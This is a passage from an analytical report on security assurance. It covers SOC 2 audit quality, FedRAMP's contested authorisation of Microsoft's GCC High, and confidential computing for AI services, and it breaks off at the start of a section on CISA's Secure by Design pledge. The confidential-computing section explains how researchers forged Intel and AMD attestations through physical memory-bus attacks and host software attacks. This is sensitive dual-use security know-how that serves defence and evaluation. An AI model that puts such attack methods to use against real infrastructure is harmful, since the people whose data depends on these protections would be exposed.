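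The allegations against Delve concern its customers in general, so they don't establish what LiteLLM's auditor tested or skipped. Even if that auditor did no work, the lack of a real audit was probably not the main cause of the breach. But a worthless report would have misled any customer who relied on it when deciding how much access to give LiteLLM.

### What the AICPA has done about audit quality

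Auditors had complained about quick SOC 2 reports before DeepDelver's post. The February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article in which Linton gave his advice described software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours and send the work to networks of small audit firms. One auditor said that any five reports from such a firm would be the same apart from the client's logo. The vendors say their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, and the auditors agree that collecting evidence automatically is useful. The auditors quoted in the article compete with those cheaper firms for business.

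In April, the AICPA published ethics guidance on deals between auditors and these vendors, which the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* summarises. An auditor's independence may be at risk if the vendor sets the audit fee, imposes a deadline or supplies a large share of the auditor's clients. Promising a "100% pass rate" may also break the rules on advertising. DeepDelver alleges that Delve told customers it had never failed an audit.

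The AICPA also changed how it checks audit firms. Under its peer review programme, an outside reviewer examines each enrolled firm's work once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that in May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that examining one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If a firm's audits seem implausibly fast, the reviewer should select several, often about five, and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If the work is identical, the reviewer may find that the audits did not meet professional standards, and the firm may then have to let an outsider review its completed audits. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers early whenever a firm with SOC 2 clients was due for review.

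These comparisons would probably catch reports like the ones DeepDelver describes, in which hundreds of results match word for word. They would be less effective against a firm that varied its wording, because reviewers only look at the auditor's records. They don't repeat the tests on the client's systems, whereas the engineers in Gujarat did repeat pollution readings. A firm could also issue hundreds of reports between two reviews, and firms outside the programme aren't peer reviewed at all. Pawlicki says that accountants who aren't enrolled, and people without a licence, violate state law if they sign fraudulent reports, so stopping them depends on state authorities.

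Pawlicki also says that most companies hire credible audit firms for SOC 2, but she gives no figures. Random rechecks like Gujarat's would provide some data. The AICPA has considered a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating audit firms a badge of quality. The badge would be informative only if it met Spence's condition.

The standard may also change. In October 2026, the AICPA published draft criteria that combine overlapping goals and add points of focus on AI risks (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). It is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new version would apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. In November, it proposed changes to how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). If points of focus remain optional, however, a company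 could still pass without a specific control against the kind of attack that hit LiteLLM.

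## FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High

A SOC 2 report goes from the auditor to the vendor's customers, and no government office reviews it. Cloud services sold to US federal agencies have traditionally faced an outside assessment, then checks by an agency that wants the product and by FedRAMP's own experts. These extra checks should make it harder for a product with weak evidence to get through. But on 26 December 2024 FedRAMP authorised Microsoft's GCC High after its reviewers had written that they lacked confidence in assessing the product's security. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reconstructed the decision in March 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

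### Assessing once for many agencies

The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011, when it was pushing agencies to move to the cloud. Before that, each agency vetted cloud services separately, sometimes interpreting the same security requirements differently. FedRAMP's motto was "do once, use many times". If a proper review takes 1,000 hours and 30 agencies want the same product, sharing one review saves 29,000 hours, but any flaw the review misses reaches all 30 agencies.

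FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with applications, so many products took a route called the agency path:

1. The vendor hires an assessment firm that FedRAMP has approved, and the firm checks the product against FedRAMP's requirements.
2. An agency does its own evaluation against the same requirements. If it accepts the risk, it can start using the product.
3. FedRAMP lists the product on its public marketplace as "in process".
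4. FedRAMP's staff review the evidence and decide whether to authorise the product.
5. Other agencies can reuse the evidence when they make their own decisions about the risk.

The agency in step 2 usually wants the product, so it has less reason than FedRAMP to look for grounds to refuse.

### Why the reviewers wanted data-flow diagrams

GCC High (Government Community Cloud High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. It combines many services, including email and Teams. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and deployed it department-wide, and GCC High's application reached FedRAMP that April. Around the same time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many products despite missing details. FedRAMP's reviewers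 had begun to examine applications more closely.

FedRAMP's reviewers noticed that Microsoft had not supplied data-flow diagrams, which show each server that data passes through and how the system protects it on each part of its route. FedRAMP required encryption in transit, so that anyone who intercepted the data could not read it.

A written promise to encrypt data in transit is hard to check without such a map, because reviewers can't test links they don't know about. Suppose an email travels from the sender to a mail server, then to a malware scanner, an archive and finally the recipient's mailbox. The scanner has to decrypt the email to inspect it. If the scanner then forwards it unencrypted, anyone with access to the link between the scanner and the archive can read it, even though the other three links are secure.

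Microsoft said producing diagrams for every service was too challenging, so FedRAMP suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the system encrypts and decrypts data. FedRAMP supplied a template, but former reviewers told ProPublica that Microsoft's diagrams were never as detailed as FedRAMP had asked.

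John Bergin, who handled the talks for Microsoft, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams and called its requests a "rock fetching exercise". The lack of a standard explains Microsoft's early attempts better than those it made after the template arrived. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Those companies built their clouds from scratch, whereas Microsoft built partly on decades-old code, and its own engineers reportedly struggled to map the system. Microsoft says that it found other ways to share the information and that its products meet federal requirements. If its engineers couldn't map the system, Microsoft would also have had trouble checking that every link was encrypted.

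### What the assessors said in private

Microsoft paid two firms to assess GCC High, first Coalfire and then Kratos. FedRAMP knew that this arrangement could discourage assessors from reporting bad news, so it encouraged them to tell its reviewers confidentially what they were unwilling to write in a report. According to a former reviewer, both firms said in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft.

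Kratos stands by its assessment, saying that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet and that Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP's rules required. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end with a firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some assessors more training.

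The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the payment system creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. It also said that an assessor with a problem should record it as a formal finding. If the former reviewer is right, an agency that read only the official report would have missed the assessors' most important point. Duflo and colleagues' reform in Gujarat went further than a private channel by taking the choice of auditor away from the factory.

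### How FedRAMP came to approve the product

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. He wrote to Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but still lacked the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorisation. The 480 hours equal about 12 weeks' work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so most of that time was probably spent waiting.

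Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, supported him. She had approved GCC High in 2020, and Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says her hiring was unrelated to her decisions about the product.

Bergin had a point, since FedRAMP approves the assessment firms, and repeating all their work would defeat the purpose of assessing once. But FedRAMP had specific doubts about this assessment. One reviewer told the department that the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside a closed part of Microsoft's system.

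A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and examined other evidence. The team got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback.

In its summary, the team also noted that refusal would affect several agencies already using GCC High, and concluded that an authorisation with conditions was "better value". FedRAMP attached a cover report in which it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the evidence carefully. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. In July 2026 Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according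 to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). That position is hard to reconcile with the approval of GCC High.

### Why earlier use made refusal costly

More organisations adopted GCC High while FedRAMP was reviewing it. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval to mean that the product met federal standards. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing, which needed cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards. Some contractors then worried that they were breaching their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP about the delay.

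A simple rule shows how this changes the decision. Let b be an agency's gain from using the product instead of the best alternative, h the expected harm from the product's security weaknesses, and s the cost of switching products later.

**Before adoption: refuse if h > b**

**After adoption: refuse only if h > b + s**

If b is $2 million, h is $5 million and s is $4 million, the agency should reject the product if it hasn't adopted it yet, but keep it if it already has. FedRAMP also couldn't estimate h. "We can't even quantify the unknowns," one reviewer told the Justice Department.

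By late 2024, FedRAMP's decision to approve GCC High was defensible. Refusal would not have made the product safer for agencies that kept using it, and the conditions attached to the approval gave FedRAMP some influence over Microsoft. The Justice Department also considered the cloud an improvement on the government's old data centres. The worse mistake was to let the product spread for more than four years without a decision. But if FedRAMP approves a widely used product whatever its reviewers find, a new customer can learn very little about the product's security from the approval.

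Microsoft also used engineers in China to maintain its government cloud, including GCC High, a risk that none of the three reviews brought to the Justice Department's attention. The department normally barred foreign citizens from such work, and it learned of the practice in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting. The security plan that Microsoft had given the department didn't mention the engineers. Microsoft says it told officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

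### The theft from an authorised cloud

FedRAMP had already authorised GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, when Chinese state hackers broke into it in 2023. They stole emails and data from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials. The White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing, which Conrad left believing that the White House supported him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. He ended the GCC High review within months.

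Authorisation did not prevent this serious breach, but better diagrams might not have either. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had logged in, and encryption between servers does not stop someone the system accepts as the account's owner. A single breach also can't show whether FedRAMP reduces the number of breaches overall.

### What FedRAMP 20x automates

FedRAMP (2025) says it was "operating in crisis" at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Authorisations took more than a year and sometimes almost two, and only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. The replacement, FedRAMP 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), regular applications opened on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for classes B and C. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet,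 2026) explains that Class B suits small-scale services that agencies don't depend on for essential work, while Class C covers products that a whole agency may use.

A 20x application is based on Key Security Indicators, which are security outcomes that software can measure. For example, if an indicator requires a second login factor on every staff account, one program might check every hour for accounts without one, while another might try to log in to test accounts with only a password. The older path relied more on written descriptions of the safeguards. The table shows the main requirements for Class C, from FedRAMP (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine.

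| Evidence | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Security indicators | At least two automated methods for each indicator, in persistent use |
| Application documents | Checked by the provider within the previous 7 days |
| Independent assessment | Completed within the previous 3 months |
| Format | Structured data that software can read |
| Reports after certification | Every quarter, covering incidents, accepted vulnerabilities, major changes and the agencies using the service |

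This evidence is much more recent than a SOC 2 report whose audit period ended months ago. It also works well for the controls that Woods and Seymour found most important, such as quick security updates, because software can check every machine every day.

However, the provider builds the automated checks, and they cover only the systems it knows about. If a company runs 10,000 servers but its records list 9,900, a program can correctly report that every listed server is up to date while missing the other 100. GCC High's reviewers faced the same problem with data flows that Microsoft had not drawn. An independent assessor might spot the missing servers. Providers remain responsible for accuracy. The Justice Department has indicted a former Accenture employee over statements about a cloud product's compliance with FedRAMP's standards, and the former employee denies the charges.

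FedRAMP's 2026 rules also relax some of the requirements at issue in the GCC High review, including for products on the older path. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive, and it expects encryption that meets the government's standard only for sensitive data. Providers document where they use that encryption, and agencies decide whether it is enough. FedRAMP has also replaced formal repair plans with a list of accepted weaknesses, because it found that companies mostly used the plans to leave weaknesses unrepaired for a long time. The list reflects this practice more accurately, but companies may feel less pressure to make repairs.

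FedRAMP has tightened other rules. In November, it told providers they have until 7 December 2026 to adopt new requirements for detecting and handling vulnerabilities. Certifications from the older path remain valid until at least the end of 2028.

### AI services at the front of the queue

In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing chat assistants that federal employees would use routinely. To qualify under FedRAMP's rules (2025), a service needs features such as single sign-on and must keep customers' data separate. It also has to be on the GSA's purchasing schedule, be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months, and have either demand from five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. None of these criteria concerns prompt injection.

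FedScoop reported that ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the priority list and that Perplexity became the second company to receive priority. According to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), the main AI services had reached different stages by early November 2026.

| Service | Status |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Full Class C, the first under the final rules |
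| ChatGPT Enterprise and API | Class C from the pilot |
| Google Gemini for Government | Class B from the pilot |
| Anthropic | Certification process under way |

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its products had reached "FedRAMP 20x Moderate", the old name for Class C. FedRAMP's marketplace did not label pilot certifications until 21 October, so before then a buyer could easily have missed that a certification was a pilot. The approved version of ChatGPT is also more limited than the commercial one, since it supports only Chat mode and developers must send their requests to a separate government address, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. An agency whose staff use the commercial version can't rely on this certification.

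The entry-level Class A builds on outside security assessments that a company already has, starting with SOC 2 Type II reports, so companies don't pay for the same work twice. But if an auditor signed a report without testing anything, as DeepDelver alleges Delve's auditors did, that weakness could carry over into a government certificate.

FedRAMP says agencies already widely use products from the pilot, though it lacks the data to show this. If one of those products later failed to meet the full requirements, FedRAMP would face the same choice it faced over GCC High. The risk should be smaller if decisions now take weeks, because fewer agencies can come to depend on a product before FedRAMP rules on it.

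### Faster decisions with fewer reviewers

The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut FedRAMP's staff and budget. ProPublica reported that roughly two dozen employees remained in March 2026, with an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP contacted 662 services in its July test of emergency contacts. If 24 employees each worked 1,800 hours a year solely on those services, they would have about 65 hours for each and no time for new applications. The review of GCC High took 480 hours without producing a clear answer. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) mentions that the program has since begun recruiting for two-year posts, so the number of employees may have risen.

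Former staff told ProPublica that FedRAMP had become little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA replies that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". A 2024 White House memo had described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP would analyse and validate companies' security claims.

The GSA's version works only if agencies review the security information they receive, and the latest evidence is discouraging. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the systems and did not always review the security reports that providers sent them. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but these reviews would have to make up for a less thorough central check.

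Automation also can't explain all of the recent speed. By June 2025 FedRAMP was deciding within 30 days of receiving an application and had authorised 104 products in under nine months, compared with fewer than 50 a year before (FedRAMP, 2025). It had not yet granted the first 20x pilot authorisations, so a simpler central review is a more likely explanation. A simpler review may be fine for an ordinary product with good evidence, but a product like GCC High needs reviewers with the time to find out what is missing.

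The best evidence for the new approach comes from testing whether providers answer email. FedRAMP began testing their contact addresses every quarter after urgent security messages failed to reach many authorised providers in 2025. In March 2026, about 127 of 635 services (20%) did not answer. In July, when providers first risked losing their certification, 652 answered and 10 failed, FedRAMP (2026) reported. Some providers may have learned from the earlier tests, but the threat of losing certification probably helped. Answering an email is easy, though, and FedRAMP has yet to show that it would remove a product that much of the government depends on.

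There seems to be no public breach rate for authorised services. Calculating one would require the number of incidents and how much agencies use each service. FedRAMP's record of changes says that in July 2026 it stopped publishing how many agencies had reused each authorisation. The new quarterly reports must list any incidents, or state that there were none, and list the agencies using the service, so FedRAMP could publish totals without naming anyone. Providers will move from the older path to 20x at different times over the next two years. Researchers could use those dates to estimate the effect of 20x on incidents with difference-in-differences, the method Kwon and Johnson used for hospitals.

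## Hardware attestation for AI computing and its failure under physical access

FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't check where Microsoft's system encrypted data because they depended on Microsoft to describe it. Hardware attestation replaces the written description with a signed message from a chip, which the customer's own software can check. Cloud companies use it to sell *confidential computing*, which keeps data encrypted in a server's memory while programs use it. If this works as advertised, an insurer can send claims files to an AI model on a rented server, and the cloud operator can't read them. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the signed message with equipment costing less than $1,000.

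Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the idea as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, a processor company such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The protection also adds little computing time. One source of delay is encrypting traffic between a server's processor and its GPU, the chip that does most of an AI model's calculations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, puts that slowdown at under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one.

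### From measurement to decryption keys

Suppose the insurer's assistant runs in a virtual machine, a software-based computer that shares a physical server with others. The *hypervisor*, the program that divides the server among them, can normally read everything they do. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are trusted execution environments for whole virtual machines. The processor encrypts each machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading or changing it. Hardware attestation then lets the insurer check that the protection is on and that the right software is running:

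1. The insurer chooses the software it will accept and records its *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes the hash of the software it loads. This is called the measurement.
3. The insurer's checking program, the *verifier*, sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The processor puts the measurement and the random number into a report and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
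5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the processor has the latest security updates, and compares the measurement with the recorded hash.
6. If everything matches, a service called a key broker releases the keys that decrypt the model and the insurer's files.

The rule in the last two steps is:

**Release the keys only if the signature is valid and the measured hash = the expected hash**

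If the operator added a line of code that copied every prompt to another server, the hash would change and the key broker would withhold the keys.

Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU, which produces its own signed report. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the links between the processor and the GPUs are encrypted, and each GPU releases its session keys only after every report in the chain passes verification.

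A report from a genuine GPU doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the insurer's virtual machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the processor's report, so that one signature covers both. The link between the two reports is only as secure as the processor's signing key.

Companies already sell AI services on this basis. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes Microsoft Azure's Confidential AI Inferencing, which runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. Microsoft publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, its system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that runs it. Anthropic has published a technical design for a similar service.

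### Apple's public software log

Comparing hashes helps only if the expected hash belongs to trustworthy software. A vendor that supplies both the software and the expected hash could give one customer a version with a back door, and the hashes would still match.

Apple tried to solve this problem with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents the system as an extension of the devices' security into the cloud. Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it puts into service and list it in a log that nobody can secretly edit, according to passages quoted by Willison (2024). A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running listed software, so Apple can't secretly send one user's requests to an unlisted version.

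Outsiders can also examine the listed software. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers start a release on their own Mac, modify it and check that the log is consistent. Apple has released source code for some components and offers up to $1 million for the most serious type of break-in, AppleInsider reported. This is much more open than a SOC 2 report that only account holders can read, and researchers can look for flaws without Apple first approving them or paying them for an audit.

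However, publication doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined a particular release closely, and a reward for finding flaws can't show how many remain. Users also depend on Apple for the physical servers. According to 9to5Mac, Apple says that even an attacker inside one of its facilities would have no technical means of targeting a particular user's data. That is a useful protection against spying on one person, but it doesn't guarantee that a compromised server would reveal no user data.

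### What a valid attestation leaves open

A matching hash doesn't show that the code is sound. If the insurer's assistant has a flaw that lets one policyholder see another's file, every server running the approved version will have that flaw and still pass the check. A matching hash also doesn't show that the model behaves well, since prompt injection works just as well inside a working TEE.

The hash may also leave out settings that affect the model's answers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) considers vendors that steer a model's output without telling users. It proposes that an attestation cover four things, along with the time:

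- the model file
- the rules that adjust or filter its output
- the settings that control how it picks each word
- the code that runs it

A customer could then detect a change to any of them, but couldn't tell whether a changed filter now hides something important. The proposal therefore also includes independent reviewers who compare the rules with what the vendor has declared.

Attestation can also fail through a relay attack, in which the customer verifies a genuine server but encrypts data to a malicious one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The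 weakness affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. An internet standards group is now using mathematical checks of such protocols while it writes a standard. These checks should help with errors in the protocol, but they can't protect a signing key that an attacker has already stolen.

### How researchers forged attestations with TEE.fail

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small research company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that involves observing a server's memory traffic. An earlier study had put the cost of the equipment for this at around $170,000, but the team did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). An attacker must open the server and control its operating system, so no one can carry out the attack over the internet alone.

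The weakness is in how server processors encrypt memory. They use *deterministic* encryption, which always turns the same data at the same memory location into the same scrambled text. If a program stores "approved" in one location on Monday and again on Tuesday, an observer can't read the word but can tell that it is the same. With enough of these patterns, the observer can work out secrets. Adding a counter that changes with every write would hide the repetition:

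**Deterministic: scrambled text = E(key, location, data)**

**With a counter: scrambled text = E(key, location, counter, data)**

Intel's earlier technology for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up this variation to support up to 1 TB on servers, which is a reasonable aim for AI models that need a lot of memory.

Chuang and colleagues used the weakness to extract an Intel signing key from a server that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for any computer, including one with no protection. The verifier would accept the signature and update status in step 5 of the procedure above, and the attacker could fill in whatever hash the verifier expected.

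The attack also defeated the checks on Nvidia's GPUs. The team didn't need to extract a key from a GPU, because they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. The forged processor report made the two appear to belong together. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation this way while running without any TEE protection. A customer of such a service would have seen a valid result while the operator could read every prompt.

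Guarding Intel's signing key more closely wouldn't be enough, because the researchers also took a key directly from the protected part of a blockchain application and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

Researchers had announced two related attacks shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap recovered a signing key for SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs, which let an attacker impersonate genuine hardware (eSecurity Planet, *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*). Battering RAM used a $50 device to interfere with memory on Intel and AMD servers, and its creators said that a full defence would require redesigning memory encryption (The Hacker News, 2025). Both attacks worked only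 on DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail worked on DDR5, so the latest servers were vulnerable too (SecurityWeek).

### The chipmakers' reply and their marketing

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or outdated data. Because it had stated these limits in a 2021 technical paper, Intel did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities. It repeated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were out of scope and that it planned no mitigations.

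This is a fair answer to the charge that the chips fail to meet their specifications. Engineers have to decide which attackers a product should stop, a decision called its *threat model*. The chipmakers leave physical attacks out of theirs and rely on data centres' locks, guards and cameras to prevent them.

Intel's threat model excludes physical attacks on memory, but buyers would not learn this from some of Intel's own descriptions of its products. In February 2026, four months after TEE.fail, Valamehr (2026) wrote on Intel's behalf in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that TDX aims to protect sensitive work "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". A technician who can open a server is an insider, but the threat model excludes what that technician can do to the memory. Intel (2026) also advertises "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" without mentioning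 the exclusion. Buyers of Common Criteria products could similarly miss the threats that a security target excluded by assumption.

Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications built on these chips use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is, so its owner can keep it at home and take it apart.

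Intel advises customers to understand how well a server is physically protected. This is sensible, but customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator must then rely on the operator for that information.

### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) presented another physical attack on DDR5 servers. It uses a device whose parts cost $159, and an attacker who controls the server's software needs only one brief visit to install it. The device makes memory keep old data when the processor sends new data to replace it, whereas TEE.fail only observed memory. The processor can't detect the old data because it still decrypts correctly.

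On Intel TDX, the researchers could read a protected virtual machine's memory and then restore the machine so that it showed no sign of interference. They could also make a backdoored virtual machine report the hash of a trusted one. The processor itself signed this false measurement, so the attacker didn't have to steal a signing key.

Intel had recommended an optional setting, cryptographic integrity, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated the memory reading only under TDX's default setting. Cryptographic integrity should stop an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it doesn't stop the forged measurement, so an insurer could still send its files to the wrong machine.

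Several other results from 2026 need no physical access, so the chipmakers can't dismiss them on those grounds. Most concern AMD:

- Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that it worked every time.
- *Mior* (2026) achieved similar results in September by interfering with how the processor sets up its memory protection.
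- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An update may not restore trust in a chip whose root secret has leaked.
- *SKYFALL* let privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines, and AMD gave the flaw an official vulnerability number.

*TDXRay* (2026) showed that on Intel processors, a malicious host can infer what a protected virtual machine is doing from traces it leaves in shared parts of the chip. The researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, all of which publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), developers can prevent such leaks by following its guidance on writing software for the TEE. That may be true, but the protection then depends on how carefully each developer wrote the application, which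 a hash can't show.

These software attacks undermine the chipmakers' claims more than TEE.fail does, because TDX and SEV-SNP are supposed to protect against a malicious host. The attacks are also often easier to fix, because companies can change software and firmware without replacing the processor.

### Three attackers compared

How much confidential computing helps depends on who the insurer is worried about.

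| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Intended protection | Demonstrated weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Whatever a stolen password or software flaw opens up, possibly the whole host | Customers' data stays encrypted even if the host falls | The software attacks, if the intruder gains enough control of the host |
| Rogue administrator | The hypervisor and other host software | The administrator can run the server but not read the data | Fabricked, Mior and SKYFALL on AMD; TDXRay on Intel |
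| Operator with hands on the server | The host software and the memory modules | Limited, since Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks | TEE.fail and DDRop |

Confidential computing most clearly helps the insurer against a remote intruder. On an ordinary server, someone who takes over the hypervisor can copy the assistant's memory immediately. With a TEE, that intruder also needs a working attack on the processor. But an intruder who logs in with a claims handler's password gets the same access as the claims handler, regardless of what the processor encrypts.

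A rogue administrator starts with more control and has more time, so the software attacks matter more here. Prompt updates probably make a large difference. The insurer's verifier can withhold keys from a processor with outdated firmware, but that check fails if the attacker can forge reports.

A valid attestation is weak evidence by itself when the operator has physical access to the hardware. SecurityWeek lists possible attackers including rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, police and people who tamper with memory modules during shipping. At a large cloud company, a thief would need access to both the right server and its software. There seem to be no public reports of criminals using these attacks. At an unknown company that rents out GPUs cheaply, one owner may control both. TEE.fail is most practical for this second kind of operator, which is also the kind customers have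 most reason to want protection from.

### Fixes and their limits

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. New hardware may take a long time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has already discontinued, partly for performance reasons, the version of SGX that resisted these attacks, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. In October 2026, Intel announced it would drop SGX from servers after its Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

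AMD has gone beyond its threat model when a fix was available. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware updates against a different physical attack, which AMD considered out of scope. AMD also announced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026, but TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* shows that these belong to its Versal family, not the EPYC processors that run cloud servers.

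For now, the main alternative is to check where a server is and who looks after it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse particular machines. Intel says platform owners can already identify the servers they control during attestation. A customer can then accept reports only from processors on a list.

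A simple calculation shows why such a list helps. One stolen signing key can be enough to fool a verifier that accepts any genuine processor. If each of N accepted processors independently has a chance p of having had its key stolen, the chance that at least one key is in the wrong hands is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

As a hypothetical example, suppose each processor independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having its key stolen. A verifier that accepts any of 100,000 processors then has a 63% chance of accepting at least one stolen key, while a verifier that accepts only 50 has a 0.05% chance. One badly guarded server can therefore endanger customers who have never used it, unless their verifiers accept only a small set of processors.

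The list doesn't help if the operator of those 50 processors is the attacker. Somebody then has to vouch for the data centre's locks, staff and repair records, usually through a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. The insurer would therefore be relying again on an auditor whom the operator chose and paid.

It could at least ask that auditor to compare the list of people who entered the server rooms with the list of people who held administrator accounts, and to report any name on both. TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's software as well as physical access to the hardware, so a cloud company can make these attacks harder by never giving the same employee both.

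## The US Secure by Design pledge and security switched on by default

A vendor can also make a design claim without an auditor or signing key. In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and critical infrastructure, tried to make such claims more specific by asking software companies to sign a Secure by Design pledge. At the launch, 68 companies signed. By June 2026 CISA listed 367 signatories, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

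### Seven goals and no penalties

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* applies to business software, including cloud services. A company that signs promises a "good-faith effort" towards seven goals over the following year. CISA also suggests how companies can show progress.

| Goal | Examples of accepted progress |
|---|---|
| More use of a second login factor | Adoption figures, or a blog post about where it is now on by default |
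| Fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product | The number of products that still have them |
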